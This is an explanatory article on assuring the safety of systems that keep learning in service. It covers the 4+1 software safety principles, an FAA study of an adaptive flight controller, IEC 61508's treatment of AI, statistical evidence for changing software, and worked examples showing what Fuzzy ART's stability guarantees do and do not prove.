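# Safety assurance for systems that keep learning: Adaptive Resonance Theory and reinforcement learning

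## What is safety assurance, and what is an adaptive system?

Safety assurance means showing, by argument and evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers do it for aircraft, railways, cars, medical devices, power stations and factory machines. Much of the work now concerns safety-related software, which is software whose failure could contribute to harm to people, property or the environment. The methods were developed for programs that people write, test, approve and then leave unchanged. An adaptive system changes its own behaviour through feedback as it or its environment changes. If it keeps changing after approval, the evidence used to approve it may no longer describe how it behaves.

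### The vocabulary of safety engineering

Most of the terms can be explained with the example of a driverless vehicle that carries pallets around a warehouse and must not hit the people walking there.

A hazard is a condition of the whole system that can lead to an accident when circumstances are unfavourable. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, give the example of an aircraft without stall warnings. For the vehicle, one hazard is moving towards a person with too little room left to stop. A collision then depends partly on whether the person jumps aside, which engineers can't control, so they work on the hazard. Risk combines the severity and probability of a possible accident. Halving the vehicle's speed should lower both.

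A safety requirement states how the system must respond to a hazard, in terms that a programmer can implement and a tester can check. Suppose the vehicle travels at 2 metres per second, takes half a second to react and then slows by 2 metres per second every second. It covers 1 metre before it starts braking and 1 metre while braking, so it needs 2 metres to stop. The requirement might then be that the vehicle must start full braking within half a second when a person is within 2.5 metres ahead. A requirement such as "The software shall be safe" would be useless because nobody could test it.

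IEC 61508, the cross-industry standard for safety-related electronic systems, grades how dependable the braking function has to be on a scale from 1 to 4, called the safety integrity level (SIL). The level depends on how much risk the function has to remove. According to *Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010), engineers typically state the integrity of a whole system as a number, such as a failure rate. For a function in frequent use, SIL 1 means fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours on average, and each higher level cuts that rate by a factor of ten. SIL 2 therefore means fewer than one per million hours, or about 114 years of continuous driving. That is too long to wait before selling a vehicle, so the evidence has to come from more than test drives.

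Much of that evidence comes from verification, which means checking that the system meets its stated requirements. Engineers might push dummies into the vehicle's path, review the code line by line, and prove mathematically that a braking command always overrides a driving command. Each result holds for one exact version of the vehicle, including its program, sensor settings, brake parameters and map, which is called the configuration baseline. If any part of the baseline changes, someone has to work out which results still apply. If part of the software has learned its behaviour from data, the baseline also includes the learned parameters, so a vehicle that keeps learning keeps changing its baseline.

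A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Kurd and Kelly's *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* quotes the British military standard 00-55, which calls for a "reasoned justification based on objective evidence". The case applies only to the stated environment, so a case for a vehicle in a warehouse staffed by trained adults does not show that the same vehicle is safe in a supermarket full of children.

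### The 4+1 principles

Software safety standards differ a good deal in their terms and recommended techniques. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly compared the main standards for aviation, cars and general industry, and identified four principles and a fifth that governs how the other four are applied. They illustrate the principles mostly with examples of failures.

Principle 1 is that safety requirements must address the software's contribution to hazards. Some infusion pumps, which feed drugs into patients, had a fault called "key bounce", in which the software read one keystroke as several, so an intended 10 mL per hour could become 100. The requirements must address this fault specifically, because a pump that delivers the misread rate still meets a general requirement to deliver the rate it receives.

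Under Principle 2, designers must preserve the intent of a requirement as they break it down into detail. In September 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, failed to slow down and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people aboard died. The original requirement, that certain braking devices deploy only on the ground, was sound because deploying them in the air could be catastrophic. Designers had translated "on the ground" into, roughly, 12 tons of weight on each main landing gear or wheels turning faster than 72 knots. The aircraft touched down banked, with weight on only one gear, and that wheel skidded on water without spinning up. The software followed its specification and did not brake. The warehouse vehicle could fail in the same way. On a wet floor that halves its braking, it needs 3 metres to stop, so it can obey the 2.5-metre rule and still hit someone.

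Principle 3 is that the requirements must be satisfied, which verification is meant to check. A probable cause of the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999 was a software error that shut down the descent engines too early. Investigators judged that testing had not stressed the software enough, particularly with brief false signals from the touchdown sensors. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that one kind of verification is not enough for complex safety-critical software. Testing cannot cover every case, and a formal proof is only as reliable as the model it is based on.

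Software can meet every requirement and still do something dangerous that nobody thought to forbid. Principle 4 therefore requires engineers to identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour arising from the design itself or from errors in development. In 2005 a Boeing 777 flying out of Perth showed its crew false readings, and its autopilot behaved dangerously. An accelerometer had failed about four years earlier, and the software had ignored it, as specified. But a shutdown and restart cleared the record of the fault, and when the back-up accelerometer failed too, the software went back to using the broken one. Hawkins and colleagues find that the standards cover this kind of software hazard analysis less than anything else on the list. The standards mostly treat hazard analysis as a system-level task, after which the programmers' job is to write correct software.

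Principle 4+1 requires confidence in the other four principles to be proportionate to the software's contribution to risk. If the primary flight computer of a Boeing 777 fails, control of the aircraft could be lost with no further safeguard, so the computer needed the highest level of assurance, including mathematical proofs. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, a hard-wired protection system backs up the computerised one. Because the two fail in sufficiently independent ways, assessors could accept less evidence for the software.

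*Principled Construction of Software Safety Cases* (Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, 2013) explains how to base safety arguments on these principles, which it calls the "immutable core" of any software safety justification. That is a strong claim, and none of the accidents it is based on involved software that learns.

### Adaptive systems

*Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines an adaptive system as one that changes its behaviour through an active feedback process when the system or its environment changes. The word "active" excludes a vehicle that looks up its top speed in a table according to the weight of its load. Its behaviour varies from trip to trip, but engineers worked out every entry in advance. A vehicle that measures its stopping distance, compares it with the expected distance and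 revises its braking parameters is adaptive, because it bases the revision on what happened.

Designers of fixed systems usually assume bad conditions and accept mediocre performance the rest of the time, whereas an adaptive vehicle can adjust its braking to the floor it is on. However, only someone who knows the vehicle's learning history can predict its performance. This doesn't mean that adaptive behavior is random. Two identical vehicles may behave identically if they have had the same experience, but no two vehicles have.

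Safety assurance depends heavily on when the learning stops. With offline learning, it stops before the system enters service, leaving a frozen model whose parameters don't change after approval. Wilkinson and colleagues count this as a use of adaptation in design, after which the feedback mechanism is no longer needed. With periodic retraining, the vehicle might run on fixed parameters for a month until engineers train a new version on that month's data. The model is frozen between updates, and engineers can test each update before release, though they may not. With online learning, the parameters change while the vehicle is operating. The FAA report calls a system "partially adaptive" if it adapts only periodically in operation and "fully adaptive" if it adapts continuously. A partially adaptive system may change without an engineer checking each update, so the label alone does not show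 that anyone tested the version now running.

Most present guidance fits the frozen model best. Wilkinson and colleagues explain that safety assurance requirements assume engineers can specify, predict and verify correct behaviour before operation. A frozen model allows this, as does periodic retraining if engineers repeat the work for every version. With online learning, they cannot do all of this work beforehand, because some of the behaviour does not exist until the system is in use.

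### Two ways of learning

Adaptive Resonance Theory (ART) is a family of neural networks, mathematical models whose behaviour depends on numerical weights adjusted by training. An ART network assigns each input to a stored category if the match is good enough, and otherwise opens a new category. A parameter called vigilance sets how close the match must be. In the warehouse, such a network might sort recurring sensor patterns and open a new category the first time the sensors detect a person pushing a trolley. Its designers built ART to learn new patterns without erasing those it has already learned, which many other networks do badly.

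In reinforcement learning (RL), a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. It learns a policy, the rule for choosing an action in each state. The vehicle might gain reward for each pallet it delivers and lose some for each near miss. Nobody tells it which actions to take, and an action can affect later situations and rewards. Trial and error poses a safety problem because the system may find out that an action is bad by taking it.

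Either kind of learner can be frozen before service or left to learn in use. Wilkinson and colleagues judge that supervised learning, in which the training data pair each input with the right answer, generally poses the fewest problems for verification. Neither RL nor ART in its basic form is supervised. Marriott's thesis, *The Application of Adaptive Resonance Theory and Reinforcement Learning*, applied the two together to mapping and control.

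### How the question arose

By the mid-1990s, engineers wanted to use neural networks in safety-critical systems but had no accepted way to approve them. Morgan and Austin (1995) reported a "lack of trusted techniques" and said there was no rigid way to specify what a network should do. They thought that if someone could write such a specification, proving that a network met it might be relatively easy, because networks are simple compared with ordinary programs.

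Aston University and Lloyd's Register, a British company that assesses safety and quality, took a more practical approach. Their 1997 conference paper, *Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications* (Nabney, Paven and colleagues), sets out guidelines by which an assessor of ordinary software could also assess a neural network. The guidelines treat the network as a statistical model, to be judged mainly by how well it handles data it has not seen. They count training data as part of the program, so developers must control the data like any other project document. Developers must also record the random numbers that start the training, so that others can repeat it. A network is reliable only where its training data were dense, so for safety-critical uses the guidelines call for a monitor to flag unfamiliar inputs in service. The lifecycle ends with continued validation, with retraining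 when necessary, and includes no stage in which the network goes on learning by itself.

Nabney and colleagues tried the guidelines on two applications. Questar, a diagnostic aid for clinicians, used a network to track sleep and wakefulness in brain recordings second by second. Its developers had tested it thoroughly, but it tended to classify unfamiliar data as wakefulness, and the working system had no check for such data. The second application was an early prototype for engine management. Nabney's group concluded that a network developed methodically and tested properly could be verified about as effectively as conventional software. Two cases are weak evidence for that, especially since one system only advised doctors and the other was still a feasibility study.

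The guidelines covered only two common types of network, the multi-layer perceptron and the radial basis function network, and only for classification and estimating quantities. Paven (1996), in a thesis from the same project, excluded unsupervised techniques, which find patterns without being given right answers and include basic ART. Nabney and colleagues also left out much of what people now want from RL by deferring networks that act as controllers in a feedback loop to later work, because these need a different kind of training and raise questions of stability.

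In 2001 the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, published Paulo Lisboa's report *Industrial use of safety-related artificial neural networks*. Kurd and Kelly describe it as an extensive review. Not long afterwards, they judged that neural networks in safety-critical settings were typically limited to advisory roles because nobody had produced a convincing safety argument for giving them a larger role.

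Kurd and Kelly also disagreed with the statistical approach. They argued that good test results and uncertainty estimates still leave the network a black box, and that a safety case for a highly critical use needs analysis of the network's internal workings. They proposed criteria requiring a network to perform its intended function, behave predictably and repeatably, tolerate faulty inputs and produce no hazardous outputs. Repeatability also applies during learning, so new learning must not make a previously correct response wrong. They did not show that any network met the criteria. One solution they mention is to allow learning during development but forbid it in deployment, which protects the safety argument from later changes but may limit performance too much.

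The uses of AI have since expanded well beyond advice. A newer HSE report draws on about 250 cases of AI in development or use, including the control of autonomous vehicles, robots and industrial processes, according to Safety+Health's *British agency report looks at AI in safety and health*. Guidance has developed more slowly. *The application of artificial intelligence in functional safety*, from the IET, a British engineering institution, acknowledges a "gap" in demonstrating that AI complies with conventional good practice, and proposes filling it with alternative safety arguments. For nuclear sites, NCC Group's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) gives the British regulator a route map and a list of areas that need research. In slides for HSE, Chambers (2025) proposes adapting established hazard analysis methods, including HAZOP and fault trees, to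 industrial AI as a possible first step towards a practical framework for assessing AI risk. The slides do not necessarily reflect HSE policy.

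## Which assurance principles fail when software keeps learning?

If software keeps learning after approval, the 4+1 principle about hazards still holds, but those about detailed requirements and unintended behaviour need changing. Testing, the main way engineers show that software meets its requirements, fails, as do most of the usual ways of gaining confidence in proportion to risk.

Much of the evidence comes from the FAA report by Wilkinson and colleagues, who examined the difficulties of assuring one adaptive flight controller. They assessed the controller against DO-178C, the guidance aviation authorities use to judge how carefully developers have written aircraft software, and its predecessor, DO-178B.

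### One controller, on paper

NASA's Langley Research Center did the first half of the study, surveying about 200 references on how systems adapt and what could go wrong. Honeywell, an aerospace manufacturer, did the second half. Its engineers found adaptive systems too varied to assess as a group, so they chose one example, a flight controller containing a model of how the aircraft should respond. When the real response differs, the controller adjusts its parameters to reduce the difference. It starts using the new values only after a trigger, such as a pilot's command or a detected failure.

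For each difficult objective in the guidance, the engineers asked its purpose, why a learning controller made it harder to meet, and what other evidence might satisfy it. Nobody built or flew the controller, and the team ran short of resources before finishing its table.

The example was also fairly easy. Honeywell left out programs that rewrite their own code or evolve by random mutation, because these looked extremely difficult to model. It also required from the start that the parameters stay within ranges that guarantee stability. The difficulties it found should therefore apply at least as much to most other learning systems, and its remedies are still proposals.

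### Hazards and requirements

Engineers can still meet Principle 1, which covers the software's contribution to hazards, because hazards are defined for the whole system. An aircraft that pitches up uncontrollably is equally dangerous whether a programmer or a learning algorithm chose the parameters. But learning adds new ways for software to cause hazards, and Honeywell set five safety objectives to deal with them.

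| Safety objective | Some of the proposed techniques |
|---|---|
| Make sure during development that the learning is stable and settles | Mathematical proofs; controller designs with known guarantees |
| Make sure in flight that it stays that way | Limits on inputs and learned values; monitors that trigger a recovery |
| Let the learner control the aircraft only when appropriate | Switches linked to monitoring of the aircraft's health |
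| Avoid dangerous jolts when the learner takes over or hands back | Gradual fading from one controller to the other |
| Keep the learner from adapting to noise or drifting away from a good solution | Learning only when the signals are strong enough to be informative |

A system is stable if a limited input produces a limited output, and learning converges when the parameters stop changing much. Stability and convergence conflict in many designs. A controller that adapts quickly may behave badly while it learns, but one that adapts slowly leaves the aircraft poorly controlled for longer.

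The objective about noise applies, for example, to a vehicle in the warehouse that hasn't braked for an hour and so has no new data about braking. If it keeps updating its braking estimate from sensor noise, the estimate can drift, and the vehicle will use it the next time someone steps out in front of it.

Principle 2, on preserving the intent of requirements, needs to change more. A detailed requirement for fixed software can specify the output for a given input. For software that keeps learning, Wilkinson and colleagues recommend requirements that specify when adaptation may begin, the allowed range for each learned value, and what the system must do if a value leaves its range.

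Suppose the warehouse vehicle is allowed to learn any braking rate between 1 and 3 m/s². On a dry floor it learns 3, and calculates that it needs about 1.7 metres to stop from its usual speed. It then reaches a wet patch where the true rate is 1, and it needs 3 metres. The vehicle may hit someone even though the learned value stayed within its permitted range. Every value in the range is safe only if the vehicle always leaves 3 metres to stop, but then learning has no benefit. Wilkinson and colleagues see a similar problem in flight control, where an estimate can be wrong within its permitted limits and still make control less robust. Abruptly returning to a default value can also be unsafe.

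Their report asserts four principles of its own:

- Assurance of the software design alone cannot make an adaptive system safe.
- Engineers must define safety objectives for the whole system, and these form the basis of the safety case.
- The system must have certain safety properties by design, and its requirements must include them.
- Engineers must validate those properties at the level of the whole system.

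These principles shift much of the work from programmers to system engineers, who must write a correct and complete set of properties for a system whose behaviour they can't list in advance. The report acknowledges that there is no reliable way to tell when the set is complete.

### Why testing fails

To test a program, engineers choose test cases, work out the right outputs in advance and compare them with what the program produces. Wilkinson and colleagues found that neither the choice of cases nor the comparison works for a learning controller. Its parameters are real numbers, so even a narrow range contains infinitely many values, and no set of tests can cover them. Testers also can't say what output to expect, because it depends on parameters that have changed through learning and that, according to their report, nobody can observe.

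Both claims are slightly overstated. A computer stores only finitely many values, though ten 32-bit parameters already allow about 10<sup>96</sup> combinations, far too many to test. Software can also usually record its own parameters. According to Honeywell's table, the controller is deterministic once its starting conditions, including the learned values, are fully specified. An investigator with the right log could therefore reconstruct what it did. But approval comes before the learning, when that log does not yet exist.

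Fixed software can also have an enormous number of possible inputs. Testers divide these inputs into equivalence classes, groups that the program should treat alike, and test a few from each. If the vehicle must brake for anyone within 2.5 metres, people at 1.2 and 1.3 metres belong to the same class. Wilkinson and colleagues wanted to divide the learned states similarly, so that one test could cover many sets of parameters. They reported that no technique for this was known and listed it as a research need.

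Later work has not produced an accepted equivalence class for networks whose weights change. Neuron coverage measures count how many of a network's neurons a set of tests activates, but each result applies to only one set of weights. Other methods can prove a property for every set of weights within a small region. Such a region could serve as an equivalence class, but the proofs become harder as networks and regions grow. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) wrote that how to verify machine-learning subsystems in safety-critical applications was still an open question.

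The difficulty affects many of the DO-178C objectives. Honeywell's engineers thought it would be hard to write correct test procedures, because these need expected results, and to show that the tests cover every requirement. They also doubted that reviewers could confirm by reading the detailed requirements and code that these preserve stability. Worst-case memory use and processing time are also harder to establish, since they can depend on what the system has learned.

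Other objectives looked little or no harder to meet, including loading the program onto its target computer, following coding standards and keeping parts of the software separate. The team also listed explaining unexpected test results as possibly no harder, which is hard to reconcile with not knowing what results to expect.

Principle 3, that the software must satisfy its requirements, still applies. Wilkinson and colleagues would meet it with more simulation and mathematical proof and less testing. In one kind of proof, called a Lyapunov proof, engineers look for a quantity, similar to energy, that falls whenever the system is away from its resting state. If they can show that it always does, the system must settle, whatever permitted values its parameters take.

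The proof covers infinitely many cases, but only for the mathematical model it assumes. If a damaged aircraft no longer behaves like the model, the proof may not apply to it. According to the report, controllers that adjust their own control parameters directly may have no safe default to return to, in which case safety assurance may depend entirely on analysis done before deployment. The report also states that some of the necessary tools did not exist.

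Proof has worked for a frozen model, one that no longer learns. Wilkinson and colleagues describe a fuel gauge in which a neural network estimated the fuel level from sensor readings. Engineers tested the network, then proved that its output stayed within bounds between the test points. According to the report, such systems also need evidence that nothing can switch the learning back on by accident.

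Engineers have had to rely more on sampling to verify systems that learn in flight. In the early 2000s NASA flew a modified F-15 whose adaptive controls were meant to let the pilot fly normally after the aircraft lost some of its control surfaces. Ladkin quotes a 2010 account by Nguyen and Jacklin, which says that engineers verified such controllers by Monte Carlo simulation, running them under many randomly chosen conditions. This can reveal faults, but it can't show that none remain under conditions that weren't sampled. NASA also flew over sparsely populated desert, a precaution that an airline can't copy.

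### Behaviour that nobody specified

Principle 4 is about finding unintended hazardous behaviour. With ordinary software, engineers do this partly by checking whether their tests have run every statement and branch of the program, since untested code may do something nobody intended. In a neural network, the same few lines of arithmetic run whatever the network has learned, so a handful of tests can reach all of them and reveal very little about the network's behaviour. Wilkinson and colleagues found this coverage insufficient for their controller, and knew of no equivalent for learned states.

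Engineers can instead analyse the learning mechanism as a source of hazards, examining what it learns from, how far its learning can go and what happens if it never settles. For example, some networks add neurons while in service, and according to the report, one could grow too large for the computer to finish its calculations in time. The analysis has to continue after approval because learning can create new hazards in service.

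### What IEC 61508 recommends

IEC 61508 matches confidence to risk, as Principle 4+1 requires, partly through tables that recommend or discourage techniques at each SIL. In the 2010 edition of Part 3, which covers software, the software architecture table lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" and "dynamic reconfiguration". Both have no recommendation for or against them at SIL 1 and are "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4.

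Sovrano and Masetti (2022) list the properties that, according to IEC 61508, AI may make harder to achieve: correctness against the specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity, predictability, and a design that engineers can verify and test. They conclude from this that the standard practically forbids AI in many critical infrastructures. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because developers may use a technique rated "not recommended" if they give their reasons during safety planning and the assessor agrees.

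The entries are also narrower than they look. One is about using AI to correct faults, and the other is about moving functions from failed hardware to working hardware. Neither covers a vehicle that keeps learning how to brake, though an assessor could well object to such a vehicle on the same grounds.

A third edition is in preparation. According to IEC (2026), voting on Part 1 closes on 13 November 2026, and the software part reached the final approval stage in June. The new Part 1 clarifies the position of AI by referring to "software technology classes", which come from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety. Class I is software that developers can build and check under existing safety standards. For class II, developers can make up for gaps in those standards with additional methods. For class III, nobody has identified sufficient methods.

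The drafts cover class I most clearly. The draft of Part 1 from BSI, the British standards body, also covers class II, but only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification whose part on examples was open for comment until April 2026. The scope of *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3*, BSI's draft of the software part, clearly includes class I but is unclear about the other two. This leaves open how the new technique tables will rate AI or dynamic reconfiguration. A system that keeps learning would be hard to place in class I as long as nobody can divide its learned states for testing.

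Ladkin doubts that TR 5469 helps with such systems at all. In his reading, the report assumes that a conventional algorithm queries a learned model and uses its output, perhaps as a prediction. An adaptive controller itself issues the commands that move the aircraft, so it can't be treated as a conventional algorithm with little role in safety. He concludes that electrotechnical standards have not adequately addressed adaptive controllers. As Ladkin acknowledges, TR 5469 also mentions outputs other than predictions, so the mismatch may be smaller than he suggests, but his point about the controller's role in safety doesn't depend on the type of output.

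### What a failure-free record proves

If tests and recommended techniques don't provide enough confidence, a good record in service might. Ladkin describes the use of statistics to evaluate safety-related software as controversial, and the IEC has revised the annex on "proven in use" evidence for the third edition. Even if everyone accepts the statistical method, the calculations make it hard to gain enough confidence this way in a system that changes.

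A demand is an occasion on which a safety function has to work, such as a person stepping in front of the vehicle. If the function fails on each demand with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* demands in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* were 1 in 10,000, a run of 29,956 demands without a failure would occur only 5% of the time. About 30,000 failure-free demands are therefore enough to claim, with 95% confidence, that *p* is below 1 in 10,000. A single failure would raise the number required to about 47,000.

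A system that faces 1,000 demands a week needs about 30 weeks to collect this evidence. If its developers update it every week, no version faces more than 1,000 demands. Setting (1 − *p*)<sup>1000</sup> equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.003, so a week without failures supports only the claim that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000 demands. That claim is about thirty times weaker than the one 30 weeks without failures would support, and the developers can make it only at the end of the week, when they are about to replace the version it describes.

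This difference affects which safety integrity level (SIL) the evidence can support. IEC 61508 grades a protective function needed at most once a year by its probability of failure per demand. SIL 2 requires a probability below 1 in 100, and SIL 4 requires one below 1 in 10,000. Suppose a fleet of about 50,000 identical devices together faces 1,000 such demands a week. If the software stays unchanged for 30 weeks, the fleet could provide statistical support for a claim at the threshold of SIL 4, but with weekly updates the support never gets beyond SIL 2.

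Online learning is the extreme case. If the system changes after every demand, each version faces only one demand. If that demand succeeds, we can claim with 95% confidence only that the version fails on fewer than 95% of demands.

Evidence from earlier versions still has some value. Thirty weeks without a failure, each with a different version, support the claim that the *average* failure probability over those demands was below 1 in 10,000. The latest version could be much worse than the average. But if no update ever made the system less safe, the latest version must be at least as safe as the average, and all 30,000 demands are evidence of its safety.

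### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

Developers can rarely be certain that an update has done no harm. Conservative Bayesian inference, which researchers at City, University of London, developed for assessing critical software, allows assessors to work with partial confidence. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts with a complete set of probabilities for how unreliable the system might be and revises them as evidence arrives, but assessors can seldom justify so much detail. The conservative version needs only one or two statements of belief and uses the least favourable set of probabilities consistent with them.

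Suppose an assessor is 90% sure, from the design and the development process, that a function fails no more than once in 100,000 demands. The least favourable case puts that 90% at exactly 1 in 100,000 and the other 10% just above 1 in 10,000, where a bad system is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After *n* failure-free demands, the assessor's confidence that the failure probability is no more than 1 in 10,000 is at least

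0.9 × (1 − 0.00001)<sup>*n*</sup> ÷ [0.9 × (1 − 0.00001)<sup>*n*</sup> + 0.1 × (1 − 0.0001)<sup>*n*</sup>].

This reaches 95% confidence after about 8,300 demands instead of 30,000, entirely because of the prior belief. One week of 1,000 demands raises confidence only from 90% to about 90.8%.

Suppose the developers now replace this version and are 99% sure that the new one is no worse. The extra doubt can lower the assessor's confidence by at most one percentage point, so the assessor can be at least 94% confident in the new version before it has faced any demands, which is far better than starting again.

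But the doubts add up. With a 1% doubt about each weekly update, the guaranteed confidence falls from 95% to 43% in a year. New failure-free demands restore some of this confidence, but slowly, because a week of them improves the odds by only about a tenth. To lose no more than one percentage point in a year without relying on those demands, the developers would have to be about 99.98% sure of every update.

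The method also needs assumptions that a learning system strains:

- **The prior belief needs evidence of its own.** For ordinary software it comes from careful design and verification, and verification is what learning undermines.
- **Confidence in an update must take account of the old version's record.** The better that record, the harder it is for the new version to be no worse.
- **Future demands must resemble past ones.** Developers often choose an adaptive system because they expect conditions to change. A system that learns by trial and error can also alter the demands it faces, for example by driving faster.
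- **Somebody must notice the failures.** A near miss that nobody records looks like a success.

When a system is retrained periodically, engineers can examine each new version and argue that it is no worse. Online learning may make a thousand changes a week, and nobody examines them individually. At that rate, even a doubt of 1 in 100,000 about each change could lower confidence by a percentage point every week. Engineers would then have to rely on the learning rule itself to show that changes do no harm, ideally through a proof that none of its updates can make the system less safe.

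## Can the stability of Adaptive Resonance Theory serve as safety evidence?

Systems that learn in service would be much easier to verify if their learning rule provably never made them less safe. Adaptive Resonance Theory (ART) is an obvious place to look for such a rule, because its designers built it around a guarantee of stable learning. That guarantee supports some narrow claims about how a network's memory can change. It doesn't show that the network's output is correct, or even that an input which got the right answer before will get the same answer after further learning.

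### The stability-plasticity dilemma

Most neural networks have trouble combining plasticity, the ability to learn new patterns, with stability, the ability to keep old ones. Suppose engineers train the warehouse vehicle to detect people in dark overalls, and later train it on people in reflective jackets. An ordinary network stores everything in shared weights, so the later training also alters the weights it uses to detect people in overalls. If the new data include no one in overalls, the network may stop detecting such people, a failure known as catastrophic forgetting. Reinforcement learning systems built on such networks can forget in the same way. Freezing the weights after the first training prevents this, but then the vehicle can't learn to detect people in jackets.

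Stephen Grossberg proposed ART in 1976 as a theory of how brains keep learning in a changing world. He and Gail Carpenter published the first engineering version, ART 1, in 1987. In an ART network, each category has its own weights. An input changes only the weights of the category it joins, and opening a new category doesn't change the existing ones.

Brito da Silva, Elnabarawy and Wunsch (2019), in *A Survey of Adaptive Resonance Theory Neural Network Models for Engineering Applications*, define stability by two conditions. A category's stored pattern never returns to an earlier value after it changes, and the network forms only a finite number of categories, even from an endless stream of inputs. Neither condition requires the network's answers to be correct.

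### Fuzzy ART, step by step

Fuzzy ART, which dates from 1991, is probably the most widely used version. It takes *d* readings, each scaled between 0 and 1, and processes them in four steps. In the formulas, ∧ means the smaller of the two numbers in each position, and bars mean the sum of the numbers in a list.

1. Complement coding turns the list of readings, *x*, into a list twice as long, *I* = (*x*, 1 − *x*). The entries of *I* always add up to *d*, so a strong signal has no built-in advantage over a weak one.
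2. For each category *j*, with weights *w*<sub>j</sub>, the network computes a choice value, *T*<sub>j</sub> = |*I* ∧ *w*<sub>j</sub>| ÷ (α + |*w*<sub>j</sub>|), where α is a small positive number. It tries the category with the highest value first.
3. The vigilance test accepts that category if |*I* ∧ *w*<sub>j</sub>| ÷ |*I*| ≥ ρ, where ρ is the vigilance. If the test fails, the network tries the category with the next highest choice value. If every category fails, it opens a new one.
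4. The accepted category learns by the rule *w*<sub>new</sub> = (1 − β)*w*<sub>old</sub> + β(*I* ∧ *w*<sub>old</sub>), where β is a learning rate above 0 and no greater than 1. With β = 1, or fast learning, the new weights are simply *I* ∧ *w*<sub>old</sub>, and a new category takes *I* itself as its weights.

This example uses two readings and fast learning. Complement coding turns the first reading, (0.2, 0.3), into (0.2, 0.3, 0.8, 0.7), and these four numbers become the weights of the first category. The second reading, (0.4, 0.5), becomes (0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5). Taking the smaller of the weight and the coded reading in each position gives (0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.5), which adds up to 1.6. Dividing by 2 gives a match of 0.8. At a vigilance of 0.75, the second reading joins the category, whose weights become (0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.5). At a vigilance of 0.85, the match is too low and the reading opens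 a new category.

The category's weights define a rectangle. In the first case, the first two weights are the lowest values of each reading, 0.2 and 0.3. Subtracting the last two weights from 1 gives the highest values, 0.4 and 0.5. The rectangle therefore runs from (0.2, 0.3) to (0.4, 0.5), and its size, the width plus the height, is 0.4.

Weights can never increase, because the update averages each old weight with a number that is no larger. The size of a box is *d* − |*w*|, so the box grows as the weights shrink. Vigilance limits this growth. An input passes the vigilance test only if |*I* ∧ *w*| is at least ρ*d*, and the updated weights can't add up to less than |*I* ∧ *w*|, so the size can never exceed *d*(1 − ρ). With two readings and a vigilance of 0.75, the limit is 0.5, and the box of size 0.4 fits. At 0.85 the limit is 0.3, which is why the second point needed its own category.

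### Bounded categories

"No category will ever be larger than *d*(1 − ρ)" is a good candidate for a safety claim. Engineers can prove it before the system enters service, and the proof covers every possible sequence of inputs. This solves part of the problem Wilkinson and colleagues had with their flight controller, where no set of tests could cover all the learned states. The proof holds as long as the program implements the formulas correctly and nobody changes the vigilance.

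Whether the claim is useful depends on what the boxes contain. The limit applies to the sum of a box's sides, so a few sides can account for all of it. If the vehicle has 30 readings and a vigilance of 0.9, the limit is 3, and a single category can cover the full range of three readings. If one of these comes from a person detector that gives 0 for nobody and 1 for somebody, the same category can include situations with and without a person.

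This could easily happen. If only the detector's reading changes from 0 to 1 in a scene the network has just learned, the match is 29/30, or about 0.967, which passes the test. The network puts both scenes in the same category, so a braking rule that relies on the category can't distinguish them.

Raising the vigilance to 0.97 solves this problem. The limit falls to 0.9, so no category can span the full range of any reading, and the changed scene opens a new category. But the network may now need a great many categories, because every combination of fully low and fully high readings needs its own. With 30 readings there are 2<sup>30</sup> combinations, more than a billion, though a real warehouse would produce only a tiny fraction of them. Engineers can't work out how much memory to buy just from a guarantee that the number of categories is finite, and a larger network takes longer to process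 each input. They can cap the number of categories, but a network at its cap has to stop learning or discard something.

Separate limits on the readings that matter would be better. Some ART variants already apply a separate vigilance test to each group of inputs, so engineers could forbid any category from mixing "person" with "no person" while letting the floor temperature vary. They would need a hazard analysis to decide which limits to set, because ART does not indicate which readings are dangerous to mix.

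### No overwriting

The second candidate claim is that the network never loses what it has learned. This is true of the stored boxes. A box never shrinks, so an input inside it stays inside and always passes that category's vigilance test. But boxes can overlap, and when an input lies inside several, the choice formula favours the smallest.

This can change an answer the network used to get right. In the worked example, where vigilance is 0.75, the box of the first category, A, runs from (0.2, 0.3) to (0.4, 0.5). Adding the next input, (0.36, 0.62), would stretch A to a size of 0.52, over the limit of 0.5, so the network creates category B for it. The following input, (0.52, 0.46), would also stretch A to 0.52, so it joins B. B's box now runs from (0.36, 0.46) to (0.52, 0.62) and has a size of 0.32.

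The point (0.4, 0.5), which joined A at the start, now lies inside both boxes. When the network receives this point again, it chooses B because B is smaller. If A means "person" and B means "pallet", the vehicle has stopped recognising a person it used to recognise, although category A has not changed.

*Deep ARTMAP (2025)*, a recent extension of the family, describes ART algorithms as "typically immune to catastrophic forgetting". This is a fair description of the stored categories, but a safety engineer also needs to know whether the system's answers change. One precaution is to keep a library of safety-critical inputs, test the system on them after every change, and reject any change that alters an answer. This would have caught the switch from A to B only if the library had included (0.4, 0.5).

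### An "unknown" answer

Many classifiers have to assign every input to a class they know, however strange the input is. An ART network can detect that an input matches none of its categories, and other software could respond by slowing the vehicle down. This resembles the monitor for unfamiliar inputs that Nabney and colleagues wanted for safety-critical networks in 1997.

While the network is learning, though, it classifies each new pattern as unknown only once. The first time a person pushes a trolley past, no category matches, so the network creates one. The second time, the same pattern matches the new category and is classified as familiar, though nobody has said whether it is safe to drive towards. Engineers could require the vehicle to treat every new category as unknown until somebody has checked it. They could also freeze the network, so that a pattern that matches no category is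 classified as unknown every time.

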